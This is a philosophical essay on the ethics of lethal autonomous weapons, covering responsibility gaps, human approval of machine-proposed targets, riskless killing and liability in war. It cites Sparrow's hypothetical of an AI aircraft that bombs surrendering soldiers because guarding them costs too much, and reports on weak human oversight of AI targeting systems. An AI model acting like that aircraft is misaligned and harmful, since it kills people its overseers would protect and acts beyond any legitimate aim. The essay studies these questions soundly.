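The Quillette essayist illustrates this with a rule: shoot any human who wears an enemy uniform and carries a weapon. Suppose an engineer installs the rule on Monday, and on Thursday the machine detects something human-shaped, in enemy uniform and holding a rifle, and fires. The essayist thinks the engineer made the decision on Monday, after real deliberation, and the machine merely carried it out, as a recorder carries out an instruction to tape a programme. Legal responsibility would fall on whoever approved the machine's settings at activation, the unit's commander, or both.

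For a rule this simple, the essayist seems to be right about who did the killing. A homeowner who rigs a shotgun to fire at whoever opens his back door has shot the burglar who opens it, even if he was asleep at the time. If a firefighter opens the door and is killed, the homeowner has shot him too. He is to blame for that death, although he never thought about firefighters, because he decided that anyone who opened the door would be shot.

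A man in uniform may be carrying his rifle across a field to hand it in, and a weapon following a preset rule will shoot him anyway. The engineer or the commander is responsible for his death, but neither of them considered whether this man should die. So the tool view can identify someone to blame for every death without answering Heyns's objection that the people who program these weapons decide in advance about hypothetical cases.

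The tool view also undermines the essayist's own slogan. If the machine decides nothing, a robot is good or bad only in the way a knife is, by how well it works. The question then becomes whether some people may kill others with an accurate weapon, and the answer depends on who they are and why they are fighting. The tool view is easier to defend than the slogan, but it is less appealing because it gives up the idea of a morally good robot.

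### An order that nobody can refuse

One can accept the tool view and still object to the weapons. In *What's so bad about killer robots?*, Leveringhaus (2016) argues that autonomous weapons only execute targeting decisions made by their programmers, but that replacing human agency in war with artificial agency is bad.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, explains the loss by separating two choices. A person makes the macro-choice by programming a weapon to attack enemy combatants. The machine makes a micro-choice when it fires at one of three soldiers within range rather than the other two. Leveringhaus doesn't think the micro-choice violates the dead soldier's dignity, since a mortar crew doesn't choose which of the men near the impact will die either. He is troubled because soldiers can refuse to carry out an order, and often have, whereas a machine that has picked its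 target will attack, leaving nobody at the point of firing who can revise the decision to kill.

This resembles Shany and Shereshevsky's argument about the freedom to spare, but Leveringhaus doesn't base it on dignity. He says only that killing an enemy can be permissible without being desirable, and that pity is sometimes a good reason not to kill. Since no right is at stake, he accepts that saving enough lives could justify the loss. His position is weaker than the absolute one Heller said he couldn't rebut. Defenders have to show that the humanitarian gains are high, but sparing three villagers and two soldiers would presumably be enough.

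Leveringhaus's objection is strongest against weapons that nobody can call back. An autonomous weapon could select and attack targets while an officer watched, ready to stop it, though Leveringhaus admits that her chance of stopping it in time might be tiny. NATO's bomber crews over Kosovo flew at 15,000 feet and never saw their targets, but each crew still had to decide whether to release the bombs. Human agency can therefore be lost by degrees, which seems a better reason to make sure the machine can be recalled than to ban every weapon that selects its own targets.

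### Sparrow's search for someone to blame

Sparrow's first argument against these weapons, in *Killer Robots* (2007), concerns machines that are more than tools. He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are clearly trying to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned or misread the scene. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should try when the machine does it.

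1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible, because they could neither predict nor control what an autonomous machine chose to do, and they may have warned its buyers about the risk.
3. It would be unfair to hold the commanding officer responsible, because her orders influenced the machine's choice but did not determine it.
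4. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and a machine cannot suffer.
5. So there is nobody whom we can justly hold responsible for what such a weapon does.
6. So it is wrong to fight with it.

Sparrow supports the first premise by saying that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them, that their relatives deserve to know who was responsible and why, and that nobody could prosecute war crimes without identifying a culprit. He allows for accidents that are no one's fault, as long as they aren't typical of the weapon.

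Under the fourth premise, a machine could take the blame only if it could be punished, and for that it would have to suffer in a way that moved us, so that we would owe it something if we had punished it by mistake. But such a machine would matter morally for its own sake, so sending it to war would no longer spare anybody. Sparrow thinks that until machines can be punished, they will be like child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but can't be fully responsible for what they do.

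The argument doesn't apply to a machine that follows the rule about uniforms. Sparrow says that weapons that merely pursue a target without supervision raise no new ethical questions, and he compares a commander who uses an unpredictable but unintelligent weapon to one who fires artillery. His second and third premises become plausible only as the machine becomes less like a tool.

The first premise is also open to doubt. Leveringhaus notes that many philosophers think whether a killing is permissible depends on the target, not the killer. Suppose a ten-year-old picks up a pistol and shoots the gunman who is firing on refugees. She isn't fully responsible for what she does, but it is hard to believe that this makes the shot wrong. Sparrow's premise is more convincing when applied to people who should not have died, such as the surrendering soldiers. Leveringhaus replies that states can answer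 for those deaths. The United States paid compensation after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and murdered Afghan civilians. But relatives can't learn from a payment who did wrong, and in that case they also had Bales himself to hold responsible.

In *Robot warfare*, Madock (2024) tries to refute Sparrow by imagining a war that only robots fight, in a zone without people, with both sides agreeing beforehand to respect the result. Madock says Sparrow would have to condemn even this war. That seems wrong, because Sparrow demands that someone be responsible for deaths, and nobody dies in Madock's war.

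### Bridges, drugs and the sharing of risk

Simpson and Müller (2015) give the most developed reply to Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They begin with the child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, and Simpson and Müller think it is obvious that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children committed. Someone who gives a dangerous task to a person not yet competent to do it is responsible for what follows, like someone who hands a learner the car keys and lets her drive off alone. Likewise, a commander who sends out a machine she can't control has chosen to take that risk.

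Simpson and Müller then ask how people assign blame when ordinary technology fails. Suppose a bridge with a posted limit of 5 tons collapses. If someone drove a 7-ton truck over it, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if the river rose to a level expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because a stronger bridge would have used money that could do more good elsewhere. They call the degree of reliability that a system ought to have its *tolerance level*.

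Sometimes one failure can't show whether a product meets this standard. If an anti-malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient doesn't show that the drug exceeds that limit, and regulators have to look at everybody who took it. The company may owe that patient compensation, but it did nothing wrong by selling a drug that was worth its risks.

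They assign blame for autonomous weapons in the same way. Public authorities must decide how reliably a weapon has to spare civilians, engineers must build it to that standard, and commanders must use it only in the conditions it was approved for. Anyone who fails in one of these duties is to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone does their part, and the standard allows the machine to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants, some civilians will die and nobody will be to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this gap. They think the important question is whether it is fair to expose civilians to the remaining risk.

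It may look unfair, because the army that owns the machines makes its own soldiers safer while the other country's civilians face a new danger they never agreed to. Simpson and Müller answer by comparing policies that each affect 20 million people. The first two policies come from the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
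| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it is objectionable because it would expose a million people to five times their original risk for the sake of everyone else. Simpson and Müller argue that good autonomous weapons are like G, because the soldiers who stay at home face no risk and the enemy's civilians face less than they would from soldiers. H would be fairer than G, but it isn't available, because the safety the machine gives its owner can't be extended to the other side.

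Their test for an autonomous weapon therefore has two parts. The weapon must expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. In the village, the machine lowers each civilian's risk from 2% to 0.5%. If better software could lower it to 0.25%, the second part of the test would require the army to use that software.

This is a good test, but it depends on what would have happened without the machine. Simpson and Müller assume that soldiers would have attacked instead. If the commander would have left the village alone rather than lose two soldiers, the machine raises each villager's risk from zero to 0.5%, and those villagers are in the same position as the unlucky million in F. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that such weapons might make states too willing to fight, and they present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient.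 They want governments to regulate the weapons instead of banning them.

Simpson and Müller still disagree with Sparrow about a commander who had excellent reasons to think her machine was safe. If it bombs the surrendering column anyway, Simpson and Müller can say that she took a fair risk and nobody is to blame. Sparrow could accept that nobody is to blame in a rare accident, but not that this is the usual outcome when such a weapon kills wrongly. A fair distribution of risk is probably enough for malfunctions, since we accept it for bridges and drugs. It is less clearly enough when the machine understood the surrender and bombed the column anyway.

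### Blaming the robot

The philosopher Zac Cogley makes this point in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*. Simpson and Müller's examples include weapons that attack only pickup trucks with heavy guns on the back, which Cogley considers much simpler than the machines that worry Sparrow. He also thinks their reasoning would lead to false conclusions if it applied to every kind of agent. Suppose a battalion is so well trained that it endangers civilians less than any earlier one and as little as possible. If one of its soldiers murders a prisoner, we still want to know whether she deserves blame.

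The first criticism overlooks their answer about child soldiers, which was meant for machines close to full autonomy. The second is more effective because statistics about risk can justify sending the battalion without excusing the murderer.

Cogley himself rejects Sparrow's fourth premise and blames the robot. He imagines a robot with "machine guilt", an internal state that registers that the robot has done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and makes it revise its view of what it ought to do. When we blame wrongdoers, we tell them that an act was wrong and ask them to acknowledge it. Cogley argues that a robot that could acknowledge its wrongdoing and change its behaviour would deserve blame. We could also disable or destroy it to express condemnation. He calls this "punishment*" because punishment in the strict sense has to harm someone.

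The proposal assumes a great deal. The robot must be sensitive to moral considerations in its own field, such as whether somebody is a civilian, and must respond to criticism from people. Cogley also supposes that it feels no pain and has few aims of its own, so that it has little or no moral status. He hopes this avoids Sparrow's trap, because such a robot could take the blame without becoming another soldier whose life we have to protect. Cogley thought such machines were a long way off but possible in principle.

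The soldiers' relatives would probably not be satisfied. An officer could tell them that the robot had admitted its fault and revised its weightings, but that sounds more like a product recall than an admission of guilt. Cogley would reply that it is sadistic to want the wrongdoer to suffer, but one can want a killer to care about what he did without wanting him to be hurt. Cogley adds that engineers might make the robot correct itself as soon as it is told of a mistake, which would make the punishment unnecessary. That is a sensible way to repair a machine, and it suggests that the punishment* was only a repair too.

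### When nobody wrote the rule

The tool view is most convincing when a person has written the rule, but many modern systems learn from examples instead. The Quillette essayist says the people who choose the training data and install the system are morally responsible for its decisions, especially if they can't explain those decisions, because such ignorance would make them reckless and negligent.

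Here the essayist changes the argument without saying so. Suppose engineers train a weapon on thousands of pictures of fighters, and it learns to treat any long object on a person's shoulder as a rifle, so it kills a man carrying a ladder. The engineers may well be to blame, but they never decided that people with ladders should die. Recklessness can make someone responsible for a death that nobody decided on. If the essayist is right about recklessness, the argument also condemns a great many possible weapons, since engineers often can't explain why a trained network gives a particular answer.

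The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn makes a similar point about chess programs. Their developers can't have chosen the moves, because the programs play far better than they do. The developers chose the rules and the aim of winning, so a defender could say they made the macro-choice. But in war the individual moves include choosing which person to kill.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, offers the fullest recent defence of the tool view for such machines. Wood follows Sean Welsh, the probable author of the Quillette essay, in distinguishing the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks people have to control only the policy loop. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. An officer can send it to an area without farms or building sites, at night, for one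 hour, and require several sensors to agree before it fires. If she understands its limits and uses it this way, the weapon is "will-extending", which means that it does what she set out to do, although she can't say beforehand which tank it will hit.

Wood excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. This matters because engineers can test a system once its training has finished, but one that keeps learning may no longer be the system they tested. With this restriction, the tool view still applies to many trained weapons, but not to the kind that Sparrow feared most.

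Wood's standard of control is less clear. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the weapon and is just using it negligently. But he also says that control requires enough competence to foresee the likely results. The second standard is better, since the first would count almost any launch as controlled. The second is easier to meet when the targets are tanks than when they are people. "Every armoured vehicle in this square" identifies the targets fairly well, but "every fighter in this village" leaves open most of the hard questions about whom to attack.

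Schwarz and Renic reject the idea behind all these defences, that programming a system whose exact actions nobody can know is the same as deciding, in the moment, to kill. Heller points to older practices such as reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic answer that even those soldiers understand what it means to kill a human being and can take responsibility for doing it.

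The officer who launches the weapon understands that too, so understanding alone doesn't separate the cases. The delay doesn't separate them either, because a missile may also hit its target long after somebody fired it. Their objection is stronger when the facts can change between launch and impact. If the man in uniform throws away his rifle after the launch, a soldier on the spot can make a new decision, while the machine can respond only in ways that its design and training already allow.

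### Eighty approvals an hour

An obvious remedy is to have a person approve each target the machine finds. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that this would work only for a while, because battles would become too fast and enemies would attack the communication links. The Quillette essayist agrees about the speed but thinks it is a reason to remove the person from the decision, since countries that wait for slow human decisions risk losing their next war.

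Schwarz and Renic think approval is already becoming mechanical. They cite a figure of 80 targets an hour in Project Maven, or 45 seconds per target, from Katrina Manson's February 2024 article in *Bloomberg Businessweek*. But the words they quote, "as many as 80 targets in an hour of work", describe a maximum, not an average or a quota. They also say decision-makers are "required" to work like this, which the quotation doesn't show.

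*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's later book, attributes the phrase that goes with the figure, "Accept. Accept. Accept.", to one officer describing agreeing with the algorithm. Kraus also reports that an American army corps, with Maven's help, passed Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on the record day. At 80 an hour, one person could have approved the record day's list in less than three and a half hours, so a burst of quick approvals need not mean that officers work at that pace all day.

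GZERO Media (2026) reports that the system's capacity has since grown from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, after the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Processing a target isn't the same as approving a strike on it, but if people had to approve all 5,000 at 45 seconds each, they would need more than 62 hours of work a day. The American military says commanders still make the final decision, but Manson warns that they are becoming less able to check the process behind it. The officer who kept clicking "accept" could see little about why the machine had flagged each target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that commanders can now have the combined system rank targets by strategic importance, so the system may also influence which targets they consider first.

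Speed alone doesn't prove that an officer approved an attack without judgement. An officer who has watched a radar station for a week may need only five seconds to approve an attack on it. A better test would be to slip some wrong targets into the list and count how many the officers reject. If an officer rejects almost none of them, her approval adds very little, however long she takes. The errors already in these lists are a separate problem, but they make this test more important.

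### What would count as a human decision

Suppose an officer sends a machine into the village at midnight with orders to attack armed men in militia uniform until dawn. At four o'clock it kills one of the ten fighters. The Quillette essayist holds that the officer made the human decision when she chose the rule, and that this decision covers the death. Wood would also require that she understood the machine well enough, and limited its task tightly enough, for the death to be an extension of what she intended. Leveringhaus would agree that she made the decision, but would object if nobody could revise it at four o'clock. Schwarz and Renic hold that the decision that matters was never made, because no human judged at that moment that this man should die.

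Writers mainly concerned with responsibility ask for something different. Sparrow requires someone to have enough control over the machine's choice to be fairly blamed for it. Simpson and Müller require responsible decisions about design, approval and use, but not a separate decision about each death. Cogley would let a sufficiently advanced robot bear the blame for its own choice, and so could do without a human decision at the time of the killing.

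Suppose the machine only proposes the fighter as a target, and an officer at a distant screen approves him after a glance, as she has approved everyone else that night. Schwarz and Renic would call this a mechanized task. Wood, who disagrees with them about almost everything else, thinks that people who simply defer to a machine have become "meat-robots pressing buttons" and have less control than an officer who carefully plans the launch of an autonomous weapon. A law that required only a person's click before each shot would therefore not guarantee what either side means by a human decision.

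## What changes if the robot has no life to lose

Heyns said that machines lack both morality and mortality. Philosophers have written far more about morality, but mortality matters too. Soldiers often kill because they are afraid of dying, and most people make large allowances for someone whose own life is in danger. Those allowances don't apply to a robot, because it has no life to lose.

Both sides accept that today's robots have no moral status. In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a technical note for the US Army Research Laboratory, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) argue that a robot might make an informed choice between options with moral implications and still not care about them, or about anything else. They cite the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, who observed that a stone doesn't care whether it lasts billions of years or is destroyed at once, and so arguably has no moral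 status. Defenders of autonomous weapons, such as Riesen, infer that a robot, like the stone, has nothing to lose and so can risk holding its fire, but one can also infer that it should not be allowed to kill anyone.

### A machine that can afford to wait

A soldier at a checkpoint sees a boy raise something that looks like a pistol. If the soldier waits to find out whether it is a toy, he may die. A robot can wait, or walk up to the boy and look. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, gives this as his first reason for expecting robots to behave better in battle than soldiers do in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He says that a robot needs little or no drive for self-preservation, so its commander can sacrifice it, and it need not shoot before it knows whether someone is a threat. He repeated the argument in a paper for the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017).

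Losing robots instead of soldiers may also reduce war crimes, because people are unlikely to take revenge for the loss of a robot. A 2006 report by the US Army's Surgeon General on soldiers and Marines in Iraq found that losing a team member was associated with more ethical violations. Arkin also lists heavy losses, and the desire for revenge that follows, among the usual explanations of war crimes.

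Arkin claims only that a robot *need not* protect itself. Whether it does depends on its owners. An army that has paid millions for a machine may program it to shoot at anyone who might damage it, and then the boy with the toy pistol is no safer than before. Also, some machines are expendable without being any more restrained. Russia's Lancet drone is built to be destroyed as it carries its warhead into the target, but it can't approach people and question them first.

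### Why it would need to kill at all

Suppose an enemy soldier is about to shoot a robot, and the robot can stop him only by killing him. A human soldier in the robot's place could say he killed to save his own life, but the robot would be killing only to save equipment. Even if there is no other way to save the equipment, necessity requires a legitimate aim, and saving equipment is not usually an aim that justifies taking a life.

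Nathan G. Wood, then a doctoral fellow at Ghent University, develops a broader argument from necessity in *The Problem with Killer Robots*. He begins by granting the defenders of autonomous weapons all their factual claims.

1. An autonomous weapon can recognize people more reliably than a soldier, aim better, and take risks that no soldier could reasonably take.
2. Force in war is permissible only if no less harmful force would achieve the same military aim.
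3. The aim is to stop enemy soldiers from fighting, and disabling them achieves it.
4. A machine as good as the one in the first premise can disable them without aiming to kill.
5. So it is wrong to build the machine to kill.

Wood supports the third premise by noting that the American military counts anyone who can no longer fight as a casualty, dead or alive. For the fourth, he proposes that the machine aim at the limbs or lower torso. He admits that some of the people it shoots will still die, but he thinks it matters what the machine is designed to do.

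His conclusion also holds for insurgents. If a state regards them as criminals, it has to try to arrest them, just as police raiding a mafia hideout may not shoot every armed man they see. If it regards them as ordinary soldiers, the argument about disabling soldiers applies. Insurgents are harder to tell from civilians, which is another reason to avoid killing. If a machine wrongly shoots a farmer in the knee, he has a terrible injury, but he is alive to receive treatment and an apology.

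Defenders could reply that no robot will be able to shoot that well. Wood can say that they have then given up part of their own case, but they may not need that part. In the village, the case for the machine depended on it killing fewer civilians than a patrol would. Recognizing that a man is carrying a rifle is a different skill from hitting his knee while he runs, so a machine could kill fewer civilians and still be unable to stop a fighter reliably without aiming at his chest.

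Wood also argues that lethal autonomous weapons would probably be illegal. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Wood accepts that the law on weapons doesn't require soldiers to aim at an enemy's legs, but he regards the robot as a weapon, not a soldier, so he thinks lawyers should treat its aim as part of the weapon. This is less convincing than the moral argument. An engineer might switch the robot's aim from chests to legs in an afternoon, and it would be strange if that changed the nature of the weapon. Wood's point that the Protocol obliges states to review new weapons is more convincing. A state that wants its robots to kill should at least have to show that killing achieves something that disabling would not.

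### Other people, later victims and expensive machines

The robot's expendability matters most when only the robot is in danger. Suppose a shot to the legs stops an armed man 90% of the time, a shot to the chest stops him 98% of the time, and if he isn't stopped, he kills whoever he is aiming at. If he is aiming at a soldier, the chest shot lowers the soldier's risk of death from 10% to 2%, which is a good reason to take it. If he is aiming at a robot, the chest shot saves nobody. But if he is aiming at a refugee, there is just as good a reason to take it as there was for the soldier, because the refugee's life is worth as much when a robot is protecting her as when a soldier is.

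Wood allows for such cases. When killing may be necessary, he would have the robot ask a human overseer for permission. If nobody answered in time, it could still use force that it didn't expect to be lethal. He admits that some civilians or friendly soldiers might die as a result, but he expects fewer deaths on average. He rejects the simpler proposal that the robot should use the least force necessary, lethal or otherwise, because he thinks working out what is necessary often takes moral judgement that a robot lacks.

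However, Wood adds that the overseer could deal with fast air combat by giving a "blanket" permission in advance, letting the machine use whatever force it deems appropriate. This concedes a great deal, because an officer who sends a machine into the village at midnight with blanket permission to kill until dawn has launched a lethal autonomous weapon. And if the machine can't be trusted to judge what force is necessary, it is hard to see how her permission would help, since she gave it before anyone knew what the machine would find.

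A fighter who gets away may kill someone next month. Wood replies that a man with a shattered knee is unlikely to go on fighting, especially without good medical care. That is probably true of a rifleman, but a bomb-maker can work sitting down, and a commander can give orders from bed. Still, future victims are a weaker reason to kill than present ones, because the prediction may be wrong and there may be other chances to stop the fighter. If five of 100 wounded fighters who escape would each go on to kill one person, killing all 100 would save five people. Someone might accept this if all 100 were certainly fighters who could have surrendered, but it would be hard to defend if ten of them were farmers mistaken for fighters.

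Wood observes that money spent replacing an expensive robot could have helped people elsewhere, so losing one may matter morally. He leaves the details aside but doubts that the loss outweighs a human life. Most people seem to agree in peacetime. A museum guard may not shoot a thief who is running off with a $10 million painting, even though its owners could have saved many lives with that money. War is different when people depend on the robot. If it is the only thing protecting villagers from a militia that means to massacre them, killing to protect the robot may be a way of protecting the villagers.

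Another difficulty is that many armed drones fire missiles such as the Hellfire, which can't be used non-lethally. Wood answers that a person could approve each missile launch, and that small drones with light firearms may be better value, since a Hellfire cost about $117,000 and a rifle round costs cents. He wants to ban only lethal autonomous weapons. His ideal is Canning's "dream machine", which would take an enemy's rifle, saw it in half and hand back the pieces. Wood thinks this is probably decades away, and until then his non-lethal robots would mostly shoot people in the legs.

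### Dallas and San Francisco

Police have already used a robot to kill somebody. On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas and wounded seven. Police cornered him in a building and negotiated for hours. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman* (2016), he then suddenly began firing again with an assault rifle. Officers used a bomb-disposal robot to place a pound of C-4 explosive behind a wall next to him, then detonated it. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016), a briefing for Congress, describes the robot as a remote-controlled machine with a camera and an arm. People chose the target, steered the robot and set off the bomb, so it was not an autonomous weapon. But the robot had no life to lose, which makes the case a good test of the argument from necessity.

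The police chief, David Brown, said every other option would have exposed officers to grave danger. 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* quotes a department statement that called the robot a last resort to save the lives of officers and citizens. Johnson was plainly liable to be killed if nothing milder would stop him. More officers might well have died storming his position, and the police had no duty to try it just to make his death look more like a fair fight.

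But a robot that can carry a bomb to a gunman may be able to carry tear gas, smoke or flash grenades instead, which James notes police have fitted robots to deliver. Gas might have failed and left Johnson armed with his rifle. Waiting was also dangerous, because he had talked about explosives. The public facts don't settle whether gas or more time would have worked. But "the alternatives were too dangerous for our officers" is an incomplete defence once a robot is available, because some alternatives would have endangered only the robot.

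One expert James quotes thought the method hardly mattered, since circumstances that justify lethal force justify it "in essentially every form". This is true of the choice between a bomb and a sniper's bullet if the suspect has to die and nobody else is at risk, but the expert overlooks the possibility that a new tool can make killing him unnecessary. Other experts worried that police who can kill without danger to themselves will find it easier to do so and have less reason to keep negotiating. James reports that the Pentagon transferred 479 bomb-disposal robots to police between 2006 and 2014, so many departments could have copied Dallas.

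In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police use remote-controlled robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and the risk outweighed any other option for using force. A senior officer would have had to authorize it, after officers had tried milder tactics or concluded that these would fail. The board reversed itself a week later, after protests, and barred the practice for the time being. The original policy contained something close to a necessity condition, but it left the judgement to the police, who might not have considered everything a robot could do short of killing.

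### Whether the killer must risk something

Some critics object to riskless killing even when it is necessary. Their argument offers another answer to Skerker and colleagues' question of why soldiers may kill each other at all. Paul Kahn, a legal scholar at Yale, writes in a passage reprinted in Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015) that, figuratively, the willingness to die creates the licence to kill. He thinks soldiers may kill each other in self-defence because each side threatens the other.

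In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), Kahn concludes that when one side no longer faces any danger, war has to become policing, with different rules about when to use force. Robert Mark Simpson (2015) explains the idea with a "Superpower" fighting an "Underdog" that cannot threaten it. In that case, the usual justification for killing the Underdog's soldiers no longer applies, and the Superpower has to treat them roughly as police treat suspects. Wood notes that his own argument reaches much the same conclusion, with robots that disarm and arrest people instead of killing them.

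The obvious reply is that armies have long killed from a safe distance. Olsthoorn, in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, reports that the dominant view within the military is that riskless unmanned systems are not very different from high-altitude bombers. Heller makes the same reply, adding snipers and long-range weapons. If killing is ethical only when the killer risks his own life, he argues, nearly all killing in modern combat is as unethical as killing by autonomous weapons. He also thinks requiring this risk is perverse, because states would have to expose soldiers to avoidable danger, contrary to Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, and many of those soldiers never chose to fight.

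Heller answers two versions of the objection. Ozlem Ulgen holds that replacing soldiers with machines places the soldiers' dignity above that of the people they attack. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn hold that military honour requires a willingness to sacrifice, and that dishonourable conduct makes enemies too bitter to accept peace. Heller agrees that bitterness matters but says that soldiers can avoid causing it by obeying the law and behaving humanely, which doesn't require them to die. This is a good answer to Johnson and Axinn, but it doesn't refute Kahn. He concludes that the safer side should follow stricter rules, and a state can do that without putting soldiers in danger.

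Neil Renic can also answer the point about artillery. In his book *Asymmetric Killing*, which The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing* discusses, he argues that the main accounts of just war assume "structural" reciprocal risk, meaning that the danger comes from the enemy force as a whole and not necessarily from the person under attack. A gunner may shell sleeping soldiers in a barracks who can't reach him, because they belong to an army that is trying to kill his comrades. On this view, a riskless weapon is acceptable in a war that is dangerous for both sides. Robots would raise the problem only if one side fought almost entirely with machines and its enemy had no way to strike back.

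Even then, the argument leaves out threats to third parties. The ten militia fighters may be unable to hurt anyone in the army that sends the machine, but they can still murder villagers. Police can be justified in shooting a man to save his hostage even if they are in no danger themselves. So Kahn's argument may be a good reason not to kill harmless conscripts in a hopelessly outmatched army, the case where it is most plausible, but it is a much weaker reason not to kill fighters who are attacking civilians.

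Schwarz and Renic reply that few, if any, opponents of autonomous weapons hold the view Heller refutes, that a killer must physically risk his own life. The two object instead that machines are not sensitive to vulnerability and have no conception of the horror of a violent death. Skerker and colleagues similarly connect the capacity to value life with a sense of one's own mortality. A drone pilot in Nevada can have both without being in danger. On these accounts, a sense of mortality helps a killer understand what he is doing to somebody else, so the second half of Heyns's phrase adds little to the first.

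### A robot with something to lose

Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, thinks that building a robot that did understand would only create a different objection. For Zárdai, the capacities behind moral responsibility include feeling, empathy, vulnerability and knowing that one has something to lose by ceasing to exist. A machine shouldn't decide whom to kill unless it has these capacities, but it would then be so much like a person that making it solely to fight would be cruel, because its pain and fear would matter morally. A robot made only for war would have nothing else to live for, whereas a human soldier may be supporting a family or saving to start a business.

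Zárdai assumes that a machine with all the other capacities for responsibility would be conscious too. Semler, who thinks moral agency doesn't require consciousness, would allow for a machine that judges well and has nothing to lose. But if Zárdai is right, a robot fit to decide who dies would not be expendable, and its commander would owe it a justification for sending it towards the boy with the toy pistol. Zárdai also expects such robots to suffer from fear, anger and urges to flee, as soldiers do, so the robot might shoot the boy out of fear.

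## Who counts as a bad person, and whether a machine can pick them out

Waiting helps a robot at a checkpoint only if it has a description of what to look for. "Bad people" doesn't help, because it could mean enemies, lawful targets, people who are liable to be killed or wicked people, and these are different groups.

Suppose a country invades its neighbour without justification. A nineteen-year-old conscript who believes his government is guarding a captured bridge. A civilian driver takes shells to the invaders' front-line guns because the pay is good. In the capital, a newspaper editor has campaigned for the invasion for years and enjoys reports of dead foreigners. A man in the city prison has murdered three people. The editor and the murderer are surely the worst of the four, yet no soldier may shoot either of them. The neighbour's soldiers may shoot the conscript, and they may shoot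 the driver while he is making deliveries, though we have no reason to think either is a bad man.

### Why bad character is not enough

Jeff McMahan, a longtime critic of traditional ideas about killing in war, explains cases like these in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* (2011) by separating liability from desert. On his account, what a person deserves depends only on what that person has done. Liability arises only when harm is going to fall on somebody and the question is who should bear it, so it also depends on what other people have done and on what harming them would achieve.

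This means a blameless person can be liable. Suppose a careful driver's brakes fail and his car heads for a pedestrian, who can save herself only by killing him. He doesn't deserve to die, but he chose to do something that carried a slight risk to others, and she did not. McMahan thinks this small difference is enough to make the driver liable if everything else is equal.

Someone can also be wicked without being liable to be killed. McMahan holds that even a culpable supporter of an unjust war isn't liable if killing him would do nothing to reduce the danger. Shooting the editor would not stop any of the shelling, so on this view he isn't liable. He might be if his next editorial were about to set off a massacre, but the reason would be the massacre rather than his character.

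MacIntosh's appealing robot, which kills only people who deserve it, therefore seems to have the wrong instructions. It would have to spare the conscript when he was about to fire on refugees he had mistaken for enemy troops, and it might shoot the murderer in his cell.

Traditional writers on just war didn't try to pick out bad people either. McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, points out that their word "innocent" goes back to a Latin word for those who do harm, so an innocent person is someone who is currently harmless. In 2003 the economist Uwe Reinhardt complained in the New York Times about people who talk of innocent civilians as if dead enemy soldiers didn't count. But in the traditional sense, saying that a soldier isn't innocent means only that he poses a threat. He may be guilty of nothing, and his death may be as tragic as a civilian's.

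### Three standards

Under the laws of war, whether someone may be attacked depends on their status and visible conduct. Soldiers may attack a uniformed member of the enemy's armed forces at almost any time, unless he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. They may attack a civilian only while that civilian takes a direct part in the fighting. These rules apply regardless of who started the war or why.

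The moral equality of combatants leads to roughly the same answer on moral grounds. In Michael Walzer's version, the best known, soldiers on both sides lose their right not to be attacked because they pose a danger to other people. Skerker and colleagues instead base the equality on a kind of contract between soldiers. They extend it to insurgents who wear uniforms, carry their weapons openly and obey the laws of war.

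McMahan argues that Walzer's version fails on its own terms. If soldiers may be attacked because they pose a danger, then an army asleep in its barracks with no plans to fight is not a legitimate target, and an invader who opens the war with a surprise attack kills people who have kept all their rights. If these soldiers count as dangerous because they would fight if attacked, then so do many civilians.

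Walzer himself says that a bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun can't plead self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank. McMahan asks why an invader should be in a better position than the robber. Walzer answers that states coerce and deceive their soldiers into fighting. That may well excuse the conscript on the bridge, but an excuse shows only that someone is not to blame for what he did, not that he was permitted to do it.

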